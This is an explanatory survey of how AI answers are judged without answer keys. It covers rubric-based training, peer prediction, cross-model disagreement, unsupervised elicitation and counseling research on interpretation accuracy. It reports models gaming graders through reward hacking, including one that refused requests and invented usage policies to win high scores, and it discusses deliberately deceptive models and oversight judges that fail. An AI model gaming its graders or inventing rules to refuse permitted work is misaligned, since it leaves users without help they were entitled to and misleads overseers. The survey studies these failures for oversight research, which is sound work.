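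They then left out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step. They scored all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, so the comparison stayed fair. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing on the many steps that leave that criterion out, while an answer that is good in many ways still scores well. Late in training, dropping half of the criteria raised the largest model's score from the stronger judge by 2 points in medicine and 7 points in science. The peak scores hardly changed, and scores still fell after the peak, but more slowly. In science, the score fell 16 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped and 21.5 points with all of them kept.

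Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and leaving out each group as a whole.

Dropout wouldn't fix the rubric for the brother. The confident reply gains 4 points for giving a clear reason and loses 2 for stating a guess as fact. If each criterion is equally likely to be missing, the confident reply still scores higher on average. Yang and colleagues show mathematically that dropout changes only the scale of each answer's average advantage, so it can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks.

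Changing the rubric's weights would help more. If the penalty for stating a guess as fact rose from 2 to 6, the confident reply would score 8/14, or 0.57, and the cautious one 10/14, or 0.71. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes the general approach of repairing a rubric before training starts. But the person or system repairing it has to recognize the flaw, and even then the assistant may learn to put "perhaps" in front of the same guess.

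Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, introduce the criteria gradually. They worked mainly on short stories, and used a frozen copy of the original model as the judge:

1. Training starts with a single criterion, such as whether the plot holds together.
2. The model writes several stories for the same prompt. The judge compares them in pairs, and each story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.
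3. After 100 steps, the researchers add a criterion. The newest criterion always gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half.

They chose 100 steps because, when they trained on one criterion for longer, the stories kept improving on that criterion but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. With the full curriculum, quality kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, whereas training on a fixed rubric stalled within a few hundred. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

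Comparing answers in pairs helped in this story-writing experiment but made reward hacking faster in DeepMind's experiment. This may be because a story that readers prefer is largely a better story, while a judge can prefer a solution that is wrong. An explanation of the brother's silence is more like a solution, because if he has a definite motive, the most appealing account of it may be false.

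### When the stronger judge has no answer either

Nearly all of these rubric results depend on a stronger judge as the standard. DeepMind's researchers propose something similar for fuzzy tasks, using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the truth. How much this proves depends on why the judge is stronger. On a medical question, a stronger model may have information about a drug's dangers that a weaker one lacks. But when the two models judge the brother's motive, both have only the same message as evidence.

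The same tricks can also fool a stronger judge, which explains the high scores that Liu and colleagues saw. Their model had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. The large model used as the standard gave these answers high scores, even though its instructions included a rule against answers written to win high scores. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. The trained model was small and had mostly learned to refuse, yet it beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public test of creative writing.

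Verdicts can also depend heavily on the checker. Qin and colleagues took one model's rubrics for 45 tasks, along with the answers written to exploit them, and changed only how they checked for unsupported claims. The share of successful exploits was 33%, 76% or 67%, depending on the checker. All three checkers used the same certificates, so their verdicts were not independent even where they agreed.

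An overseer can treat a growing gap between judges' scores as a warning. Yang and colleagues argue that if the stronger judge were merely harsher, its scores would be lower throughout but would still rise along with the training grader's. Harshness alone would not explain why one score starts to fall while the other keeps rising. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could also change as the model changes, so they checked the answers themselves and found many repeated headings and placeholder lists with little content. Continued agreement between judges is much weaker evidence, because it may only mean that both favor the same features.

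In the example of the brother's motive, two judges might both give higher scores to explanations that go back to childhood, since such explanations are common in writing about families. Training would then produce more of them, and both judges' scores would rise, so the overseer would see no gap between the two.

An overseer can at least measure how quickly a model discovers a preference like this. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge by adding a bonus to the reward whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. Since they knew the size of the bonus, they could subtract it and see when the model began to exploit it. The model did so in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It found a bias sooner when the favored feature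 tended to occur in good answers anyway, so a bias toward childhood explanations could be easy to find, because thoughtful replies about families often mention childhood. But the method only reveals planted biases, because the judge's original biases remain in the score that Wang and colleagues use as their clean reference.

### Knowing when to stop training

If a model improves and then gets worse, a developer would like to stop at the peak. With an answer key, the developer can measure accuracy at regular intervals and keep the best version. DeepMind's researchers used their key to find the peak accuracy for each method. Without a key, a developer can't identify the peak, even from the reward. In the runs with a weak grader in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward was still at or near its highest at the end of training, long after the panel's score had begun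 to fall.

Wang and colleagues saw hacking begin anywhere from step 68 to step 478 under broadly similar conditions, so stopping every run at a fixed early step doesn't solve the problem. Stopping at step 60 would have avoided hacking every time but lost most of the real improvement in the runs where hacking began later.

The Scale AI researchers propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then hide the rubric and calculate how likely the model is to write those answers without it. Early in training, the rubric makes a large difference. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria, and when it stops shrinking, training has probably stopped helping. In all four of their main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

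That result is useful because the method needs few resources and could warn a developer that training with a weak grader has stopped improving the model. But the researchers tested it against a panel that graded with the rubric, so it tracks how well the model follows the rubric, not whether the rubric is good. In the medical run with the strong grader, the signal kept improving to the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training.

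DeepMind's approach is to use debate to keep accuracy near its peak, so that a developer who trains for too long loses little. The researchers consider this the most practical benefit of their method, but they could only confirm it on problems with known answers. They say the most important open question is whether it carries over to problems without known answers. On one of those, such as the brother's motive, a developer would see a steady reward and a judge that still appeared to reason carefully. The assistant could be giving better explanations, or it could have settled on the kind the critic finds hardest to attack.

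## Scoring answers against each other when there is no answer key

Some methods score answers only by comparing them with each other, without an answer key, rubric or stronger judge. The simplest is to ask several people or models the same question and reward those who agree, but this encourages them to give the answer they expect from others. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller who has an excellent record. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so if she is rewarded for agreeing with that buyer, she won't report the problem. Economists have designed scoring rules that remove this incentive, and AI researchers have begun to use them on language models.

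### Answers that are more common than people predict

Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer it. They earn points for an accurate prediction, and their answer earns

log(actual share who gave this answer / predicted share)

Suppose 100 people read the user's message and say whether the brother is resentful. If 40% say yes and the group predicted that 25% would, each yes answer scores log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and each no answer scores log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22.

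This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who sees resentment in the message will usually expect more yes answers than someone who doesn't, so she thinks the group will underestimate the number of yes answers and expects yes to score well. Prelec showed that in a large group whose members start from the same assumptions, honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest.

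The same comparison can pick out correct answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said "yes" and expected nearly everyone to agree. The minority who said "no" probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outnumbered, so "no" was more popular than the group had predicted. Across 490 questions about capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer produced 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

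Prelec and colleagues say the method can also handle questions nobody can verify, such as what would have happened if history had gone differently. They prove that with ideal respondents it finds the best answer the available evidence supports, but caution that this answer may be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. That is a serious problem in the brother's case. The people who knew about Harrisburg had a fact the others lacked, but everyone who judges the brother has read the same message. If a minority have read a popular book on mourning, answer "grief", and expect most people to say "resentment", then "grief" could easily be surprisingly popular whether or not the book is right about him.

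### Scoring a report by the forecast it supports

Peer prediction asks people only for their answers. In the version by Miller and colleagues, the system pairs each rater with a reference rater, uses the first rater's report to forecast the reference rater's report, and scores the forecast.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. Buyers like a good one 85% of the time and a poor one 45% of the time. A buyer who dislikes the product concludes that it is probably poor, but still sees a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it. If she is paid for agreeing with the next buyer, she should falsely say that she liked it.

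Under peer prediction, the system forecasts a 54% chance that the reference rater liked the product if she reports "disliked", and 71% if she reports "liked". Her score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the reference rater's actual report. Her expected scores are:

- Honest report: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69
- False report: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

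A rater does better by being honest, because this scoring rule gives the highest expected score to the forecast that matches her real expectations. Miller and colleagues prove that the system can always set the scores so that honesty is a strict equilibrium, as long as different experiences lead to different expectations about the reference rater. This means that if the reference rater is honest, any dishonest report has a lower expected score.

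That condition matters because if every buyer says "liked" whatever happened, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is higher than they would score by answering honestly. The system also requires figures such as the 85% and 45%, which nobody has for claims about resentful brothers.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a language model to make the forecasts, so nobody has to supply these figures. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Each round has three roles:

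1. The source is the participant whose answer earns the score.
2. The target is a participant whose answer has to be predicted.
3. The expert is a separate model that estimates the probability of the target's answer, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. Despite its name, it can be much weaker than the participants.

The source earns

log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

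If the expert's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the source earns log 2, or about 0.69. If it falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the source loses the same amount. The participants take turns as source and target, and each one's final score is the average of its scores as a source.

Subtracting the second term removes the reward for everyone giving the same answer regardless of the question. An expert that has learned to expect this answer gives it a probability near 1 both times, so the source's reward is about zero. Qiu and colleagues draw on an earlier theorem that if all the models share a prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities to how everyone will answer, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward.

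The score should also favor participants that know more. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess which mistakes others will make, while someone who makes the mistake can't usually work out the right answer from it.

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to repair it by training it on pairs of answers, one with a high peer prediction score and one with a low score. The answers came from four participants, all copies of the 8-billion-parameter model, one of which was instructed to deceive. The only expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many. The training recovered most of the lost accuracy without using the answer key, and worked better than training on the verdicts of an LLM judge with 7 billion parameters.

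This shows that peer prediction can restore answers a model could already give, but not that it can teach a model anything new. The same training had little effect on ordinary models that nobody had made deceptive.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could tell honest participants from deceptive ones. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of an LLM judge, the judge did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. The researchers' explanation is that a weak expert can't answer the question alone, so its forecast depends heavily on what the source wrote. An honest answer makes the forecast much better and a deceptive one makes it much worse, so the two are easy to tell apart.

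A strong expert removes this advantage. In a further test, the correlation between the scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the stronger expert. The correlation for a 7-billion-parameter LLM judge was 0.24, so an overseer who has a capable judge and little reason to fear deception may do better to ask the judge directly.

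### When participants start from different assumptions

Models trained on different data won't share a prior. Qiu and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, for participants and experts whose priors are random draws from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

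Here I₀ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, and L₀ limits how far two priors can differ. ε is the most anyone can expect to gain by lying, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and |A| is the number of possible answers. A large pool helps because a lie that suits one expert's assumptions won't suit the others'.

Suppose there are four possible motives, I₀ and L₀ are both 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 5%. The formula then requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts. Those numbers are enough to guarantee the result, but the method may work with far fewer, as it did in the experiment with four participants and one expert.

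### An honest answer can be false

In both theorems, honesty means that each participant reports its own answer, whether or not that answer is true. This may not matter much on a mathematics problem, since capable models are often right. But suppose that nine of ten models have learned from novels and advice columns that distant brothers resent something in their childhood. The tenth says that the brother is ill and hiding it, and happens to be right.

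All ten models are honest. When one of the nine is the source and another is the target, the expert's probability for the target's answer might rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and the source gains 0.69. When the tenth is the source, the probability might fall to 0.2, and the source loses 0.69. The one correct answer gets the lowest score, so training on these scores would discourage it. The tenth model could score higher by adding that most people would blame resentment, since this helps the expert predict the other answers, but it would earn those points for knowing the stock explanation.

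Some of Qiu and colleagues' results point to the same problem. With one fairly large expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but better when two or three were. A smaller expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. These participants were instructed to lie, unlike the nine models in the example, but the expert receives only the answers and can't distinguish the two cases.

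The method also worked better in some subjects than in others. Qiu and colleagues compared models' average scores with their accuracy in each field and found a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Explaining a brother's silence is probably more like a humanities question than a mathematics one.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

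An overseer can use other models more modestly, by treating disagreement as a sign that an answer may be wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give a second model the question and the first model's answer, then measure the probability the second model assigns to each word or word fragment in that answer. If the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, the second should assign "1942" a low probability. Their measure of how improbable the answer is to the second model is called cross-model perplexity. A related measure, cross-model entropy, is how uncertain the second model's predictions are at each point in the answer.

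They compared these measures with the first model's own uncertainty, which doesn't flag errors the model is confident about. The figures below are the chance that a measure rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | First model's own uncertainty | Better of the two cross-model measures |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.73 |
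| Trivia with a source text | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Trivia without a source text | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| School mathematics | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The cross-model measures helped most on exam questions and added little or nothing on trivia. For one pair of models with almost the same accuracy on trivia, perplexity scored 0.42, worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the signal disappears when the second model has the same knowledge gaps as the first.

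On school mathematics, it worked much better to have the second model solve the problem and check whether the two answers matched. This scored 0.90 but took more computation. One likely reason is that there are so many possible wrong numbers that two models rarely arrive at the same one by accident. There are far fewer familiar explanations for why a brother stops calling, so two models can easily choose the same wrong one.

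Disagreement would still be useful in the brother's case. If one model answers "resentment" and another answers "grief", the overseer has good reason not to let the assistant state either as fact. The overseer learns much less if both answer "resentment".

### Searching for labels that fit together

Unsupervised elicitation looks for consistency among one model's answers to many questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, take a large set of claims and search for the true-or-false labels that fit together best. They score a set of labels by

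U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can infer each label from all the others, and α sets how much this counts. Penalizing contradictions helps to rule out trivial solutions, such as calling everything true. The search works like this:

1. Give a few claims, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another claim and have the model label it, using the existing labels as examples.
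3. If two labels contradict each other, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true, change them to the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, usually discard the change, and become stricter about this as the search goes on.

Developers can then train the model on the finished labels. On a test of common misconceptions, a model trained this way was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% for one trained on the correct labels. On checking solutions to school mathematics problems, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%. The method also did better than human annotators at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, with about 80% accuracy compared with their 60%.

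*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of such methods, argues that the missing supervision comes from pretraining, when the model learned from a huge amount of text. That would explain why the search works for mathematical correctness, an idea the model has already learned well. Wen and colleagues also built a task where the search couldn't work, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule.

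In the brother example, the search might find a pattern the model knows well, such as what advice columns usually say, and label claims by how well they fit it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports failures of this kind. Its tests covered a range of related methods, including one that uses less compute than Wen and colleagues' search and that earlier work had found to produce labels about as accurate.

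- They added a remark to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation did much less harm.
- They asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.
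- They mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident on the value judgments as on the mathematics.

Combining several methods helped in some cases, but none worked reliably. The mathematics result is particularly relevant because users often include their own theory in the message. If the user writes that the brother has always been bitter, the search could label explanations by whether the user would agree with them. Canavan and colleagues could detect such failures because they had the correct labels for their test questions. They warn that without such labels, a failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

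### Would a larger and more varied pool help?

Qiu and colleagues' second theorem calls for a large pool of models with varied assumptions, but the pool's size and variety only reduce what a model can gain by lying. The theorem does not show that they make a shared mistake less likely. If most of the population believes that distant brothers are resentful, a larger sample will contain more models that honestly say so.

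Adding models also provides less new information than it appears to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine LLM judges made errors on the same items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With a million judges and the same average correlation, the formula gives only 2.56. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, less than one such item would be expected in the whole set. The judges also shared a tendency to report contradictions that weren't there, much as the nine models in the example all tend to find resentment.

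Models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes were known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods and designs as possible causes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the value of variety more directly, with 15 models from five families. They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that two models both accept. If each model accepts a false claim with probability p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

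false agreement = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

When the error rate p is 20% and the correlation between errors ρ is 0.36, false agreement is 9.8%. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, and even independent errors would leave it at 4%.

When the researchers judged claims with a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. Mixing families therefore helps a little at best, and each model's error rate matters at least as much.

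*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. More capable models should make fewer mistakes, at least on questions that have answers, but the mistakes that remain are harder to catch by comparing models.

An overseer can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give each model two opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted in their written answers were false, but this check could prove an error rate of only 2% to 11%.

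The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and consistently reject the true one. Suppose two models accept "he stopped calling out of resentment" and reject "he stopped calling for some other reason". They would give the same answers whether or not he was resentful. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of the unlabeled verdicts can tell these two situations apart.

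Reading the models' internal activity helps somewhat. A detector trained on known shared errors ranked a false claim as more likely to be wrong than a true one 82% of the time on data similar to its training data, but only about 65% of the time on new datasets. A detector for motives would need labeled examples, which no one has.

Variety in evidence is the kind most likely to help. A participant that had read the brother's own messages could know something the others didn't, just as the people who knew about Harrisburg did.

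## Counseling research: comparing an interpretation with expert formulations

Counseling researchers cannot check a therapist's interpretation against a client's actual motives, so they use expert judgment instead. Trained raters study what the client has said and write a case formulation, a structured account of the client's main problems and recurring patterns and of what sustains them. Researchers then judge how closely the interpretation matches the formulation, and they call it "accurate" if it matches.

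The substitute is only useful if separate raters arrive at similar formulations, and early attempts went badly. In *The consensus problem in psychoanalytical research* (1966), Seitz described a group of psychoanalysts who tried and failed to produce formulations they could agree on. He concluded that they disagreed about what was centrally important because some read much more into the material than others. In *Core conflictual relationship theme* (2020), Tallberg, Ulberg and colleagues recall this failure and test a quick version of the best-known later method, which is designed to keep inference to a minimum.

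### Finding a client's theme

Lester Luborsky and Paul Crits-Christoph developed the Core Conflictual Relationship Theme method, or CCRT. They assumed that people repeat one central pattern in most of their relationships, including the one with their therapist. The full method has four steps:

1. Researchers transcribe therapy sessions, or an interview in which the client tells stories about important people in their life.
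2. Trained raters mark each story about an encounter with someone else, whether it happened or the client imagined or dreamed it.
3. Other raters code three things in each story: what the client wished for, how the other person responded or was expected to respond, and how the client responded.
4. The raters count the codes. The most frequent wish, response of the other person and response of the client together form the theme.

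Raters usually choose from standard lists, with eight broad categories for each of the three parts. They are supposed to code what the client literally said, but even simple stories need some judgment. In an example from Tallberg and colleagues, an old friend drops in for coffee when the client wants to read. The client pretends to be pleased, resents the visit, and thinks the friend would be sad if he knew. The codes are a wish "to be distant and avoid conflicts", a friend who is "upset", and a client who responds by opposing and hurting others. But the friend doesn't know, so he isn't upset, and the client has opposed him only inwardly.

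Suppose the user whose brother stopped calling sees a therapist and tells five stories:

| Story | Wish | Other person's response | User's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the brother to help choose the funeral music, but "he couldn't be bothered" | To be close | Rejecting | Disappointed |
| Sent the brother a birthday message and got no answer | To be close | Rejecting | Disappointed |
| Invited a colleague to lunch, heard she was busy, and never asked again | To be close | Rejecting | Unreceptive |
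| Told a friend about the funeral, and the friend changed the subject | To be understood | Rejecting | Disappointed |
| Asked a partner to come to the cemetery, and the partner came | To be understood | Helpful | Accepted |

The most frequent codes are "to be close" (three stories), "rejecting" (four) and "disappointed" (three). The theme is therefore that the user wants to be close to people, but they reject the user, who then feels disappointed.

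This theme describes the user, not the brother. The brother may have said "choose whatever you like" about the music and meant it kindly, but the raters code the user's version. If an assistant said that the brother was rejecting the user, the claim would match the theme well because the user sees most people as rejecting, but the match would not be evidence of what the brother feels.

### Rating an interpretation against the theme

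Raters can compare an interpretation with each part of the theme separately. Suppose they use a scale from 1 (no match) to 4 (full match), and the therapist tells the user, "You reach out because you want to be close, and when people turn you down, you get angry with them." The interpretation scores 4 for the wish and 4 for the other person's response, but only 1 for the user's own response, because the stories contain disappointment and no anger.

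Suppose the therapist says, "You feel guilty that your parents kept you at home, and you want your brother to forgive you." This could be true and very useful to the user, but it scores 1 for the wish because nobody in the five stories asks for forgiveness. Since the theme comes from what the client said and an interpretation goes beyond that, the method can give a low score to a true interpretation about something the client avoids mentioning. Psychodynamic therapists are often looking for such things.

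A high score may also reflect shared training. *Therapist Interpretation, Patient–Therapist Interpersonal Process, and Outcome in Psychodynamic Psychotherapy* (Schut, Castonguay and colleagues, 2005) describes a treatment in which the therapist works out the client's CCRT and then interprets parts of it to the client. If judges later apply the same method to the same client, a match partly shows that therapist and judges learned the same procedure. Schut and colleagues put "accuracy" in quotation marks when discussing this research and mention "suitability" as an alternative.

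### How far raters agree

Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each decide whether 100 clients have the wish to be close. Each says yes for 40 clients, and both say yes for 26. Both say no for 46, so they agree on 72 clients. If they had ignored the clients and said yes at random 40% of the time, they would have agreed on 52% (0.4² + 0.6²). Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

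Tallberg and colleagues found something similar. Their raters, all experienced clinicians, chose categories from their overall impression of a two-hour interview rather than from transcripts. Average kappa was 0.33 for wishes, 0.44 for other people's responses, 0.45 for the client's own responses, and 0.41 overall. Kappas for individual pairs of raters ranged from 0.26 to 0.60. The usual labels for such figures are "fair" and "moderate", though the researchers note that the cut-offs are arbitrary.

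Raters agreed least about wishes, perhaps because they find wishes hard to score literally and begin to interpret. This low agreement matters for questions about motives because a wish is the part of the theme most like a motive.

Agreement is higher with the full method. In an early study of 35 patients, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.70. Those figures are weighted kappas, which tend to be higher than unweighted ones because they give partial credit when, for example, one rater's most frequent category is the other's second most frequent. But a 2019 study of therapy sessions reported unweighted figures of 0.55 to 0.61, so partial credit probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Experience also seems to help. In a study with 16 raters, agreement was 0.70 for experienced raters and 0.58 for inexperienced ones, though the raters scored only two patients.

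### Accuracy and outcome

Crits-Christoph, Cooper and Luborsky (1988) used the CCRT to test whether patients do better when their therapists' interpretations are accurate. According to a review by Zilcha-Mano and colleagues, the study had 43 patients and 28 therapists, and trained judges rated the accuracy of the interpretations in two early sessions with each patient.

The researchers measured outcome in two ways. Patients and a clinical observer rated the patient's general adjustment before and after therapy, and the researchers corrected the gain for how well the patient was functioning at the start. Patients and therapists also rated how much the patient had benefited. The correlations with accuracy were:

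| Part of the theme | Gain in adjustment | Rated benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Wish and other person's response | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Patient's own response | 0.07 | 0.16 |

A correlation of 0.44 means that accuracy accounts statistically for about 19% of the variation in patients' gains. That is a lot for two sessions, but with only 43 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.65. The interval for the 0.07 correlation goes up to about 0.36, so we can't be confident that accuracy about the patient's own response matters less.

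We also can't tell whether accuracy caused the gains. A patient who tells clear, consistent stories gives the therapist an easy theme to match, and might have done well anyway. Measuring accuracy early makes it less likely that the therapists were accurate because their patients had already improved. Later reviews found that accuracy predicts outcome but could not show that it is the cause.

Even if accuracy did cause the gains, the interpretations were accurate about the patient's own account. In the made-up example, the user might benefit from hearing "you expect people to turn you away", whether or not they do. The correlation would be the same if the friend who changed the subject had only been embarrassed.

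There is little later evidence from this kind of measure. *Strengths and Limits of Psychodynamic Intervention Rating Scale (PIRS)* (Palmieri, Cimmino Picone and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 11 patients that also scored interpretations by how well they matched the CCRT. A better match was associated with a better outcome only in sessions where therapist and patient repaired a strain in their relationship. A result from one type of session in 11 patients could easily be due to chance.

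### Plan formulations

Silberschatz, Fretter and Curtis (1986) compared interpretations with a different standard, the plan formulation. It is based on a theory that frightening beliefs cause clients' problems, and that therapy should above all disprove these beliefs when they arise in the client's interactions with the therapist (*Responsiveness in psychotherapy*). Raters write down the client's beliefs and what would help the client overcome them. They then rate how well each interpretation fits this plan.

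Suppose the user believes that anyone they ask for help will resent it. "You stopped asking your brother because you assumed he would mind" could lead the user to question the belief, so it fits the plan. "You do ask a lot of people" would seem to confirm the belief, so it would fit badly even if it were true. A plan rating therefore depends both on whether an interpretation describes the client correctly and on whether the theory predicts it will help.

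The researchers chose three patients at random from a larger group with depression or dysthymia, a milder but long-lasting form of depression. Clinical judges rated how well each interpretation fitted the patient's plan. The researchers compared these ratings with changes in the patient's experiencing, which is how deeply the patient was involved with their feelings while talking. The correlations were 0.54 for the patient whose therapy went very well, 0.28 for the one with a moderately good outcome and 0.25 for the one with a poor outcome.

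These correlations compare different interpretations given to the same person, so they aren't open to the objection raised by the 1988 study, that some patients are easier both to understand and to treat. But the result concerns only the patient's immediate reaction, and a false interpretation can also move someone deeply. The patient who improved most had the strongest correlation, though with only three patients this could easily be a coincidence.

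Raters who share a theory can also agree closely without being right. In *The relationship between plan compatibility of therapist interventions and patient progress*, Tishby and Messer (1995) rated therapists' statements to two patients against two plans. One plan was cognitive-dynamic, and the other came from object relations theory, which explains many problems by a conflict between what people want from others and how others respond. Raters agreed closely with each other whichever plan they used, so their agreement could not show which plan described the patients better, or whether either was right.

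Tishby and Messer also used a better test, whether a plan predicted progress. Statements that fitted the object relations plan predicted progress within sessions in the middle of therapy for both patients, and early in therapy for one of them. This is some evidence for that plan, because the statements might well have predicted nothing. But it comes from only two patients, and a plan can help a therapist say useful things without correctly explaining why the patient suffers.

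The accuracy studies therefore support the fairly narrow claim that clients tend to respond better when an interpretation fits a formulation that raters with a shared theory built from the client's own account. The studies did not test whether the client described other people accurately or whether the theory was right about the client.

### Language models that write formulations

AI researchers have begun to grade language models against expert formulations. In *InsightFlow*, Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues (2026) used a small model, Llama-3 8B, to turn transcripts of 46 first therapy sessions into diagrams of each client's problems. The model listed the client's current problems, long-term vulnerabilities, recent triggers and whatever kept the problems going. It then marked, for pairs of these factors, whether one caused the other. In a sample diagram of an addiction case, arrows lead from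 boredom, absent parents and a nearby drug dealer to heroin use, and from heroin use to the risk of homelessness.

Two clinicians had drawn their own diagram for each session, and the researchers treated these diagrams as ground truth. One pair of clinicians covered half of the sessions and another pair the other half. The researchers scored the similarity of any two diagrams from 0 to 1:

| Diagrams compared | First 23 sessions | Other 23 sessions |
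|---|---|---|
| The two clinicians' | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| The model's and clinician A's | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| The model's and clinician B's | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model's diagrams fall within the natural variability of human ones. That is true only of the first group, where the model's diagrams resembled each clinician's more than the clinicians' resembled each other. In the other group, the clinicians' diagrams were more alike, and the model's were clearly less like either clinician's than those were like each other. In general, the more experts disagree, the easier it is for a model to fall within the range of their disagreement.

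The similarity score also compares only the shape of the diagrams, such as how many links each factor has and how the links cluster. Two diagrams could get a perfect score while naming completely different causes. A separate comparison of the wording gave average scores of about 0.7, which suggests that the model and the clinicians mostly found similar factors. But this kind of comparison may also give a high score to two statements that reverse cause and effect, such as "he drinks because he is lonely" and "he is lonely because he drinks".

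Even a perfect measure of agreement would not show whether an interpretation is accurate. Suppose two clinicians and a model each answer a yes-or-no question about the cause of 100 clients' problems, and each is right or wrong independently of the others. If each is right 80% of the time, any two will agree on about 68 clients (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). They will also agree on about 68 if each is right only 20% of the time, which could happen if all three had learned the same mistaken theory.

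Gupta and colleagues also asked clinical experts to rate the model's diagrams without knowing where they came from. Average scores were a little above 3 out of 5, but kappa among the experts was close to zero. For one group, it was −0.02 on whether the diagram's factors could be traced to the transcript, which an overseer can check. Kappa can be low when most ratings are similar, so these values may exaggerate the disagreement.

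### Language models that score therapy

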